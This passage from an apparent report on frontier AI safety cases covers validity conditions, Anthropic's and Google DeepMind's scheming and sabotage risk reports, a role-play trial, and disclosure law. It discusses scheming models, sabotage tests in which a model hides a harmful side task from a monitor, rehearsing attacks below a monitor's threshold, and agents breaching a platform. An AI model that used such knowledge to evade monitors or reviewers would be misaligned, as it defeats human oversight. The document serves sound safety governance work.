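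The plan covers only the requirements that someone has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents involving modern aircraft to the safety requirements themselves or the analysis behind them, and report that none came from a failure to check that a system met those requirements. For example, before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The company should therefore compare the plan with its hazard log and treat any open hazard that lacks either a requirement or a test as having no evidence yet.

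## Setting the conditions under which the case holds

A safety case covers one system in one setting for a limited time. If the company later updates the model, gives it to another team or connects it to new tools, the published argument no longer describes the system and setting in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that even a well-built case "degrades silently". To prevent this, a developer writes validity conditions into the case, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for, and makes them specific enough to check.

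### Conditions, triggers and monitoring

A validity condition is part of the claim. If the claim covers one version of a model and the company installs another, the case no longer supports using it, even if the new version is safe. A re-evaluation trigger is an event that requires the developer to review the case, which may well remain valid. The reviewers suggest four triggers: a model update, a jump in test results, a change in who uses the system or for what, and new information about threats. Monitoring is the routine collection of data, such as near-misses and odd behaviour, so that the company can tell when it has reached a trigger or broken a condition.

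If a company sets triggers for reassessing a case but no conditions under which the case lapses, it can go on reassessing indefinitely while the system keeps running. It still needs the triggers, because without them it would learn that the case had lapsed only on the day it happened, with no replacement ready.

Triggers also have to come early enough. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lists the first external deployment of a new model as a trigger for a risk assessment. A safety case about internal use needs an earlier trigger, because staff usually get a model before customers do.

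The case should also state what happens when a condition fails. RobotCorp, the fictional company in Barrett and colleagues' trial, sensibly bars its coding agent from merging code into the product after any change to the agent's model version, scaffolding or permissions. The agent may only propose code changes until the new configuration passes its tests. Engineers can keep working in the meantime, which makes the company more likely to follow the rule.

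### Making each condition measurable

**Model version.** The case needs an exact model identifier, because one product name can cover several versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a March and a May version. The case also needs a rule for small changes. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) exempts "patch" training that uses less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on fine-tuning the evaluated model, as long as the company doesn't expect the patch to change the model's alignment. A developer that borrows this rule should add its patches together, because twenty patches of 4 percent come to 80 percent. The developer should also list the model's variants. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses alignment separately for variants of Claude Opus 4.6, including one that refuses fewer requests.

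The case can set conditions on deployment, such as the number of users, the permissions, the kinds of task, the volume of work and the number of people watching. One warning sign in Anthropic's pilot report is a risky deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see much of what the model does. The report doesn't derive that figure, but someone inside the company can check whether a deployment falls below it. Other conditions depend on outsiders, for example that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Someone at Anthropic has to keep watching for signs that one does.

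**Capability level.** To set this condition, the developer needs a test score and a margin. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues set a margin to cover the improvement they expect from a year of better prompting and scaffolding, and from further training on the order of a tenth of the original pre-training compute. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Margins suit inability arguments, since a developer can add the expected gain to today's score and see whether the total is still below the danger level. They work less well when the case depends on a model's good behaviour. Anthropic notes that even a little fine-tuning can change that behaviour significantly, and nobody knows how to express such a change as a margin.

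An expiry date guards against changes that nobody thought to list among the validity conditions. The date should have a specific basis, such as when the next full round of tests is due or how much the system's use is expected to grow. The author also has to distinguish the period in which the system acts from the period in which harm can appear. For example, RobotCorp's claim covers three months of the agent's work but counts harm over the whole life of the robots that contain code it wrote. Suspending the agent would not remove code that customers already have, so the RobotCorp team also plans to audit every shipped version after a confirmed case of scheming, and to recall products if the audit fails.

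### Four months for immediate successors

According to the reviewers, the Google DeepMind paper on scheming limits its case to "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. They object that this boundary is informal and lacks measurable criteria.

The limit is hard to apply to a real model. The four months ended in late July 2025 if they began with the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, and in September if they began with the paper in May. Google DeepMind published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, so that model fell within the limit only if the four months began with the paper. It is also unclear whether a version built to reason for longer counts as a successor. The company tested Deep Think separately, so it didn't have to decide whether the case covered it.

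The Gemini 2.5 Pro card has a related rule. The company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests won't reach the critical level. This is better than specifying only a number of months because it includes a margin. But the margin has to be larger than the progress made between two rounds of tests, and readers need an estimate of that progress to judge whether the margin is large enough.

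The reviewers' deeper objection is that Google DeepMind is working to improve the abilities its safety case says are missing. An agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work unaided. Stealth draws on creativity, structured thinking and planning, all of which customers want. Deception requires understanding what other people believe, as does good conversation. In most industries a safety case becomes invalid through wear or neglect, but this one would become invalid through the developer's main business of making its models more capable.

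The test scores suggest that this happened slowly. Google DeepMind's best model solved two of eleven awareness tests in May 2025 and three in November. Four months therefore looks like a reasonable guess in hindsight, but the next jump could be larger.

Later models also appear to differ in ways those scores don't capture. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. In the simulated scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved around 2 to 3 percent of the time, and up to 8 percent when an automated tester tried to provoke them. An inability case can still hold after such a finding, since its starting assumption is that the model is misaligned. But the company then has less reason to hope that a model that gained the ability wouldn't use it.

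The reviewers ask for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. Google DeepMind could have built one from its own tests, for example by reopening the case whenever a model solved more tests than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Deep Think solved a third awareness test, which would have reopened the case.

Outsiders can use such a rule only if the company keeps publishing the scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported gains on its misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* points out that the company gave no details, so readers couldn't see how much margin was left.

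### Anthropic's scope of applicability

Anthropic's pilot report argues that Claude Opus 4 poses a very low risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. It ends with a table of thirteen claims on which the argument depends, each with examples of what would throw it into doubt. Some of those examples have numbers:

| Subject | What would throw the report's conclusion into doubt |
|---|---|
| New versions | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use without a fresh alignment audit |
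| Reasoning | A new model improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Sabotage skills | A new method more than halves Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| Training | A new model has five times the reinforcement learning of the last covered model, or gains equal to five times the compute |
| Oversight | No human expert routinely reviews a critical safety or security function in enough depth |

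Anthropic then applied the table to its newer models. After a lighter audit and a check against each of the thirteen claims, it judged that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1. The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, because Sonnet was more capable and both were better at noticing they were being tested. Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions before it applied to them.

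This is a much better rule for reuse than "immediate successors within four months". A reader can see which part of the argument a new model could undermine, and the rule excluded two of the three models that the company tried it on. The two companies also seem to disagree about how quickly their arguments go out of date. Anthropic regards three months of progress as enough to call its audit into question, while Google DeepMind allows four months in its statement. The comparison is rough because their arguments differ, but it suggests that the four-month limit needed justification.

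Anthropic's rule also has gaps. Its limit on training compares each new model with the previous covered one, so two successive models could each use four times as much reinforcement learning as the one before and both pass, even though the second would use sixteen times as much as the original. The limit on reasoning should catch most such cases because its baseline is fixed at Opus 4, so every limit with a moving baseline needs to be paired with one whose baseline is fixed.

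The limit on sabotage skills is looser than it sounds. In one version of a test that requires a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and failed in 74 percent. A model would reach the limit, which is half that failure rate, only if it succeeded 63 percent of the time. At that rate, the claim that it can't reliably hide what it is doing would be hard to defend.

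The report also has no expiry date. Most of its thirteen entries are triggers for investigation, circumstances that "potentially undermine" a claim until someone investigates, though Anthropic adds that much larger changes would call for a full revision and new approval.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low for any model within the report's scope, and that Opus 4.1 was within it. The second judgment rests partly on details of how the two models differ, which Anthropic removed from the public version, a redaction METR thought reasonable. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models, which is one of the quantities the rule depends on.

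Anthropic has since changed its approach. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recalls committing to write a new sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid difficult and subjective judgements about what a model can do. This trigger is simpler and harder to dispute. But METR (2026) summarises one of the report's main claims as covering "any model trained under our current standard practices in the near future". Neither "standard practices" nor "near future" has an obvious boundary, so this claim has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's four months.

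### A limit for the invented company

The invented company can calculate one of its conditions. Its hazard log allows 0.001 outages a year from the agent's changes to settings that reach all customers at once. If the agent makes *n* of these risky changes a week, the log's estimates for harmful changes, reviewers' misses and the staged release give an expected number of outages per year of

52 × n × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 0.05

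Setting this equal to 0.001 gives *n* ≈ 385. The agent now makes 200 a week, so its use can nearly double before the case no longer shows that this hazard is within its target. Passing 385 won't suddenly make the service dangerous, and the top-level claim may still be true if other hazards use less than their share, but the company would have no argument for that claim.

The target is a yearly figure, so one busy week doesn't matter much, and the company applies the limit to a four-week average. If the agent's use grows by 10 percent a month, the average will reach the limit of 385 changes a week in about seven months. The company sets the case to expire after six months and requires a review at 300 changes a week. At that rate of growth, this leaves about eleven weeks to find a solution before the limit is reached.

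The limit depends on the figures used to calculate it. The limit of 385 a week assumes that the staged release stops 95 percent of the harmful changes that reviewers miss, but the test plan only requires the company to show that it stops at least 90 percent. At 90 percent, the limit drops to about 192 a week, which the agent already exceeds. To justify 385, the company has to run 59 missed faults through the staged release instead of 29, and the release has to stop them all. The company wouldn't have noticed this without working out the condition.

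### Three updates to the agent

Suppose the company is considering three changes, one at a time. It could move to a new version of the model. It could let the agent carry notes from one project to another, instead of keeping separate notes for each as it does now. Or it could let the agent edit live databases to correct customers' records.

| Claim | New model version | Shared memory | Access to live databases |
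|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open live databases | Holds, after a new attempt to get round the settings | Holds if the notes contain no passwords | False |
| No change goes live without approval | Holds, after the same check | Holds | False for database edits, unless the company extends review to them |
| At most 1 in 10,000 changes to shared settings is harmful | Unsupported | Retest | Probably holds |
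| Reviewers miss at most 1 harmful change in 100 | Retest | Retest | Probably holds |
| The staged release stops at least 90 percent of what reviewers miss | Retest | Retest | Probably holds |
| The test servers can't slow the live service | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The agent makes fewer than 385 risky changes a week | Keep counting | Keep counting | Keep counting |

The new version weakens the evidence most. The old model's record of clean changes is a poor guide to how the new one will behave, so the count towards 30,000 restarts at zero. The new model's mistakes may also be harder for reviewers to spot, because they look more like good code. The claims that depend on permissions mostly hold, because the company enforces permissions outside the model. Its security staff should still retest the permissions, as a more capable model might find a way round them that the staff missed.

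Adding shared memory doesn't change the model, but one wrong note could lead to the same mistake in dozens of projects. The agent could also learn which changes reviewers reject. An inability argument would need new tests, because memory can increase a system's situational awareness.

Access to live databases does the most harm to the case, even though it leaves most of the rows intact. Database edits don't pass through code review or the staged release, so the agent would have a new way to take the service down that neither safeguard could catch. To judge an update, the company has to go back to the hazard log, look for new hazards and check whether the remaining claims cover them, rather than just count the claims that survive.

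### When a customer reuses the case

Most companies that use a frontier model didn't build it. A customer can test its own set-up, but it knows little about the model's training or the model's failures elsewhere. A component safety case from the developer would fill that gap if it states what the customer must do for the safety claim to hold.

Other industries have standard documents for recording these conditions. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, a component comes with a safety manual. In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used. Railway suppliers list "safety application conditions". Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same practice. They also want developers to describe a model's known failure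 modes and to publish test results in a form customers can use to decide how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand.

If the invented company bought its model from a supplier with a component safety case, the conditions might be:

- The customer uses the named version and has turned off automatic updates.
- The agent has no access to the internet or to live databases.
- Someone other than the person who set the task approves every change.
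- The agent doesn't share memory between projects.
- The customer can tolerate any loss too small to count as harm in the supplier's claim.

The customer can check the first four against its own system model. The last one is easy to overlook.

#### What RobotCorp could carry over

The RobotCorp trial is the most detailed attempt so far to use Google DeepMind's case as a component. Four people spent twelve weeks playing RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers. They found some of the case useful. They used its argument as one of three lines of defence against sabotaged code, alongside code review and physical limits on the robots. They also inherited a list of doubts from the original authors and later reviewers, and could have used the published test results as evidence.

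The team couldn't carry over the conclusion because it was about Google's own staff under Google's oversight, its threshold for severe harm was far too high for RobotCorp, and it had too many unresolved doubts. The team also tested four of its simplifying assumptions, such as that AIs and people are alike in how they hide things, and found that none was close enough to the truth to rely on.

The assumption that people watch an AI as well as they watch each other caused the most trouble, because Google DeepMind's case gives no measurement that could disprove it. The team withdrew it because "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", and replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch a set share of deliberately planted harmful changes. The imagined attacker writes code at least as well as the best reviewer, has read the whole codebase, and can spread an attack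 over many small changes. The change removed four of the ten doubts about oversight that the team had collected, because the new claim doesn't require a reviewer to outsmart the agent. But RobotCorp has no results yet for any of these checks.

The team recommended deleting the inherited argument from the next version because the rest of their case describes it as flawed. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind's argument was actually an argument from control rather than inability.

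The trial was a role-play, and its lead author had also led the critical review of Google DeepMind's case, so the team already knew the weak points. A real customer might have been less demanding, but any customer would face the same mismatches in oversight and harm threshold. The developer could fix both by stating its assumptions and offering claims at several levels of harm.

A true inability case would be the most useful component, because it would hold whatever controls the customer had. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such cases will remain possible for the most capable models. They point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and showed both stealth and situational awareness. A case that a model is safe everywhere because it is aligned would be equally useful to customers, but they know of no such case. For now, each customer has to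 design its own controls and prove that they work.

### Keeping the case current

A dynamic safety case is connected to live data about the system. Each claim is linked to its evidence and to the claims it supports, so when evidence goes out of date, software can flag everything that depended on it. If the invented company switched model versions, the software would immediately flag the estimate that 1 in 10,000 changes is harmful, then the hazard log entry, and then the top-level claim.

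The measurements that drive this are safety performance indicators, a term from the safety of self-driving vehicles. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average time a review takes, describes how things are going. A safety performance indicator belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold beyond which that claim is no longer credible. The invented company might use these:

| Indicator | Review the case at | The case lapses at |
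|---|---|---|
| Risky changes a week, four-week average | 300 | 385 |
| Harmful changes that reviewers catch in a year | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful changes that reach the staged release in a year | 1 | 2 |
| Months since the last full review | 5 | 6 |

If the company's estimate of about one catch a year is right, reviewers have about a 2 percent chance of making four or more catches in a year, so four catches would be a good reason to stop believing the estimate. A low count is less informative, because it could mean the agent is doing well or reviewers are missing more.

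Indicators of this kind can be falsely reassuring. A hazard that isn't in the log has no indicator, and the agent might help write the software that does the counting. RobotCorp's case treats the agent's involvement as a separate hazard and does not rely on a checking tool that the agent has worked on until an independent tool confirms the result. A person still has to reread the argument now and then, because every indicator can stay within its limit long after the reasoning has stopped making sense.

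Every published version of the case needs a number, a date and a list of changes with the reason for them. Old versions should stay online so that customers who relied on one can look up its claims. Google DeepMind does part of this by keeping four dated versions of its safety framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, on its website. The RobotCorp team went further within its own document. It left the withdrawn assumption about oversight in place, marked as withdrawn, with the reason beside it, so reviewers can learn more than they could from a clean new text.

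A developer that withdraws a safety case should publish a notice wherever the case appears. The notice should state which claim failed, on what date, which versions and uses are affected, and what the developer is doing in the meantime. If the developer withdrew the case because of an exploitable weakness, it can warn customers first and publish the details later. A case that expires also needs a notice. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 still cites the 2025 scheming paper as its example of a safety case, although the paper's four months had run out months earlier, however they are counted. Readers who follow the reference have to work out for themselves that the argument was about an older model.

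### Whether fast releases make conditions pointless

Frontier developers release models every few months, so a sceptic could say that any fixed condition will be out of date before anyone has read it. Anthropic's pilot report partly supports this. The company completed the main draft on 20 August 2025 and the final version on 26 October, by which time it had released two models that the report didn't cover. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months. If they had begun on the day the paper appeared, they would have finished with one of the four months left.

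But those documents would have gone out of date even without the conditions, and readers might not have noticed. If Anthropic's report hadn't stated its scope of applicability, someone reading it in October could easily have assumed that it applied to Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also use the conditions to work out which parts to redo. Anthropic could cover Opus 4.1 with a lighter audit because it had written down what the original argument depended on.

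The objection is stronger when it concerns evidence. The invented company needs almost three years of clean changes to support its estimate of how often the agent does harm, and it will probably want a new model long before then. If every update resets the count to zero, no version will have enough evidence. A dynamic safety case doesn't solve this, because it shows the latest figures immediately but doesn't make evidence accumulate faster.

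The company can rerun the new version on old tasks, and it can keep the old version for changes to shared settings while the new one builds up a record on work where mistakes do little harm. Most importantly, it can make the case rely more on claims that stay true after an update, such as that the agent can't change its own permissions and that the staged release works the same way whoever wrote the code. If the case still depends mainly on the behaviour of one model version, the company has to choose between updating less often and giving the agent less access.

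## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A finished safety case is likely to contain details the developer should not publish, such as the exact rules a monitor applies or the steps by which a model could help someone make a pathogen. Most of the rest can be public. The developer should therefore decide item by item, because if it makes one decision for the whole document, it will withhold everything to protect the most sensitive paragraph.

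### Sorting the material

The developer first lists every claim, record and piece of evidence in the case, then splits any item that mixes harmless and sensitive details. For example, "how we monitor the agent" splits into the fact that a monitor exists, how often it catches planted faults, and the patterns it looks for. The developer then marks each item as public, open to trusted reviewers, or internal.

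An item should be public unless the developer can name the harm that publishing it would do. That means saying who would use the detail, what they could do with it, and whether they could easily get it elsewhere. Embarrassment doesn't count as harm. If the harm is real, the developer should look for a less precise version that is safe to publish, such as a range instead of a figure, or a result without the method.

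If no such version would be useful, the item goes under controlled disclosure to trusted reviewers, people outside the company who see it on agreed terms. The internal group should contain only things the argument doesn't depend on, such as passwords, customers' data and the names of junior staff. If the argument depends on something no outsider has seen, readers have to take the company's word for it.

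Harmless items can become sensitive when combined. A company could safely publish its reviewers' overall success rate, but with a breakdown by type of change, an attacker would know which type to use. Someone with security experience should therefore read the whole public version before it is published.

The developer also has to explain what it left out. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues recommend stating that additional evidence exists, explaining its role in the argument and, where possible, giving trusted reviewers access to it. The developer should also say who has already seen the evidence and what they concluded. Without this information, readers can't tell whether something missing from the publication is also missing from the safety case. The reviewers, for example, couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had a hazard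 log it hadn't published.

The invented company with the coding agent might sort its material like this:

| Item | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim, system boundary and expiry date | Public | Nobody can check the case without them |
| Limit of 385 risky changes a week | Public | It reveals how much the agent does, but not how to defeat a safeguard |
| Share of planted faults that reviewers miss | Public | An attacker gains little from the overall figure |
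| The planted faults themselves | Trusted reviewers | The agent could learn to recognise them |
| Patterns the automatic checks look for | Trusted reviewers | Anyone who knows them can avoid them |
| Passwords and customers' contracts | Internal | The argument doesn't depend on them |

Once it has run the exercise with the planted faults, the company could publish a note like this one, which is also invented:

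> We have withheld the 300 faults we planted in the agent's work because we will reuse some of them. They are the evidence that reviewers miss at most 1 harmful change in 100. Two engineers from an outside testing firm have seen all 300 and judged about 40 easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. We will publish the set when we retire it.

The note is more useful than an assurance that the evidence is sound because it gives readers a reason to doubt the result. If those 40 faults don't count, the company has only 260 fair trials, and its 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

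As a last check, the author should delete everything that will be withheld and reread the case. Any claim that has lost all its evidence needs a label, so readers know they can't check it.

### What the public can see of each record

A developer can nearly always publish the system model's list of components, its boundary, the human roles, the number of users and the kinds of tools. It usually can't publish exact permission settings, network details or the names of security products, because they would help an intruder plan an attack.

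Deciding what to publish about monitors is harder. Security engineers prefer safeguards that still work when the attacker knows the design, as a good cipher does if its key stays secret. An AI monitor has no such key, so someone who knows its instructions and alarm threshold can rehearse an attack until it scores below the threshold. The developer should withhold those details but publish what the monitor covers, how often it works and how well it did when testers knew its design. If it fails badly in that test, the developer should also disclose that the safety case depends on keeping the design secret.

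The hazard log can be public in the form described earlier, with general causes and controls. Entries on biological weapons need more caution, because a description of the risk pathway may be a partial recipe. The public entry can state that the model might help a novice produce a known pathogen, how severe that would be, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains. It shouldn't identify the steps where the model helped most, or the questions the model answered better than an expert. Biologists with the right clearances can check those details.

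A criticality analysis contains few secrets, since it describes how bad a failure would be and who could stop it. The main exception is a named weak point, such as the one server whose loss would disable every monitor. The developer can state publicly that the weak point exists but give its location only to reviewers.

Validity conditions lose most of their value when they are secret, because outsiders can't notice that a condition has failed if they don't know what it was. Some conditions depend on figures that a company keeps confidential, such as the computing power it used for training. In those cases, the developer can publish a ratio, as Anthropic did when it set a limit of five times the reinforcement learning of the previous model, and let a reviewer confirm the underlying numbers.

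Test evidence often needs splitting as well. The developer can publish the test design, the results and a few sample tasks, and share the remaining tasks only with reviewers.

### Choosing the trusted reviewers

A reviewer adds little if the company pays them and they may not speak publicly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives a usable definition of independence. An external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Companies that sign the code also may not retaliate against evaluators of released models for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days.

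A developer could offer similar terms to the reviewers who read its withheld evidence. Reviewers should be able to publish what they saw, what the developer refused to show them, and whether the withheld material supports the claim it is cited for. METR did much of this for Anthropic's pilot report. Barrett and colleagues add that access should increase with the criticality of the decision. A highly critical system needs more than one reviewer, because readers who can't see the evidence can't catch a reviewer's mistakes.

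### How Britain publishes reactor safety cases

Safety cases are usually confidential, but Britain makes an exception for new reactor designs. In the Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine a design before anyone builds it in the country. The company behind the design publishes its safety submission online, without the commercially confidential and security-sensitive parts. Anyone can comment, and the company responds. The regulators read the full version and publish their own assessments, including the points that still need work.

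This is an example of the three-way sorting from an industry with serious trade secrets and a real risk of sabotage. It shows that a company can remove the dangerous details from a very long technical argument and still leave something worth reading.

Frontier AI differs from nuclear power in three ways that matter here. Nuclear regulators have the expertise and authority to insist on seeing what is withheld from the public, so some people who could object still see the redacted details, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own reviewers. Assessing a reactor design also takes years, and a frontier model may be out of date before a review of that length has properly begun. Finally, an AI model, unlike a reactor, may be able to read its own safety case.

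### Arguments for and against publishing

The main argument for publication is that it allows outside scrutiny. A company can get some scrutiny from trusted reviewers without the risks of publishing, but there are few of them and they may share the same assumptions. Barrett and colleagues read Google DeepMind's case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. The same reasoning favours having many readers who have never met.

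Publication also helps a field settle on common standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. This comparison was possible only because the frameworks were public, and a company can't easily call a measure impractical once a competitor has committed to it. Published safety cases could have the same effect. Frameworks are only promises, though, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

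Customers also benefit, since they can reuse parts of a public case, as the RobotCorp team did with Google DeepMind's argument. If a company gave the case only to paying customers, a firm deciding which model to buy couldn't compare suppliers.

#### Misuse and trade secrets

Some details of a safety case should be withheld because they could enable misuse, but most don't carry that risk. Readers can judge whether a company tested its filters properly without seeing a pathogen's recipe. However, a developer may misjudge which details are dangerous, and it can release a withheld item later but can't take back a published one. When a developer is unsure about an item, it should therefore share the item with reviewers first and set a date to reconsider publishing it.

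Trade secrets matter mainly where the argument depends on how the company trained its model. Competitors would learn a lot from the training data, the methods and the amount of computing power used at each stage. A safety case needs few of these details, and ratios or a reviewer's confirmation can replace most of them. Companies can easily abuse the trade secret label, because outsiders can't check whether something is a secret. A company that has to give a reason for each item it withholds will find it harder to apply the label to merely awkward information.

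#### Models that read about their own tests

One objection to publishing, that the model itself may learn from what is published, has no close parallel in older industries. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data of the model it is meant to examine. The model could then pass without having the skill being tested, or recognise the test and behave differently. An agent with web access could look up the test while taking it. A scheming model could also learn from the safety case which safeguards the developer relies on.

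There are partial remedies. Test authors can put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. The EU code lists respecting these markers as one way to keep an evaluation sound. But news stories and blog posts that describe the test won't carry the marker. Holding back most of the tasks and writing new ones for each model is more effective but takes more work.

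Damage from a leak is hard to detect from scores. Google DeepMind released its stealth and awareness tests in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later did better on the awareness tests than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Because the newer model is more capable overall, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the tests were also in its training data.

As for the safeguards, the best reply is to write a case that still holds if the model has read it. The invented company's permission settings don't become weaker when the agent knows about them, but its reviewers might become less effective if the agent learned what they tend to overlook. If a claim would fail once the model knew about it, the author should treat that as a defeater whether or not the company publishes the case, because the agent may find the same information in the company's files.

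#### Lawsuits and bad publicity

If a hazard listed in a published safety case later causes harm, lawyers can quote the hazard log to show that the company knew about it. California law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

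Keeping the case private doesn't remove this exposure, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. The Californian rule also exempts statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A case that lists its own doubts is easier to defend under that exemption than a confident summary. The more realistic danger is that lawyers will make every claim too vague to be false. Stelling and colleagues found many such claims in safety frameworks, where companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause. Vague claims would defeat the purpose of a safety case, so the company's lawyers should review the claims but not have the final say on how precise they are.

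A company that publishes a detailed case also invites criticism that a secretive competitor avoids, which could discourage it from publishing again. Reviewers can reduce this discouragement by showing the developer a draft, as Barrett and colleagues did, and by distinguishing one company's failings from those of the whole field. But these courtesies don't change the incentive much. A larger change would require customers, investors or governments to treat having no public case as worse than having a flawed one.

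### What the law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to publish a full safety case. The EU code comes closest, since developers who follow it write up much of what a safety case would contain, but they submit it mostly to the regulator.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

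Before a signatory puts one of the most advanced models on the market, it has to write a Safety and Security Model Report. The main contents are:

- a description of the model, its versions, how people use it and how the company intends it to behave
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
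- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- the process for identifying risks, the estimates of those risks, and the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or the reasons for not using one

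The third item requires signatories to state validity conditions, and OpenAI repeats this requirement in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If one of the conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes with the reasons for them.

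A Model Report is not quite a safety case, because the code doesn't require a structured argument or a criticality rating, and the company can keep its description of how the model fits into larger systems on file until the regulator requests it. The deadline also depends on putting the model on the market, so a model used only by the company's staff may not have a report.

The EU's AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish only a summary for the public, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the code doesn't require it to include the justification or the conditions under which the justification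 would no longer hold.

#### California

California's SB 53, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

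Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement is similar to the note that Barrett and colleagues recommend, but it does not cover omissions. Since the law requires only summaries, a company can omit its entire hazard log without redacting anything.

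The public learns even less about internal use. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so giving it to the company's own staff doesn't require a transparency report. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A safety case like Google DeepMind's, which concerned internal deployment, could therefore stay unpublished.

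The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the harder task when companies disclose the evidence as a summary.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final version closely follows California's law, with a few important differences. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the main duties. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report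 critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents. The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. These duties could therefore grow, and the department could ask for more detail about the reasoning behind a release. A developer that has signed the EU code and sells an advanced model in Europe has already had to write down its justification, its safety margins and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. Most of the extra work in publishing a safety case for that model would be deciding what to publish and what to withhold.

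## Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes more than any of these laws requires. Since October 2025 it has released a series of documents with arguments about the size of the catastrophic risks from its models, and its own policy has required it to continue the series since February 2026. The documents are much like safety cases, with numbered claims, evidence and stated doubts. The latest also reveals that an earlier one relied on a safeguard that was switched off for thousands of people.

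### From a pilot to a regular report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of the reports, covers Claude Opus 4 and describes itself as practice for future obligations. No decision depended on it, because Anthropic had determined that the model was below the capability threshold that would have required such a report. METR and an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews.

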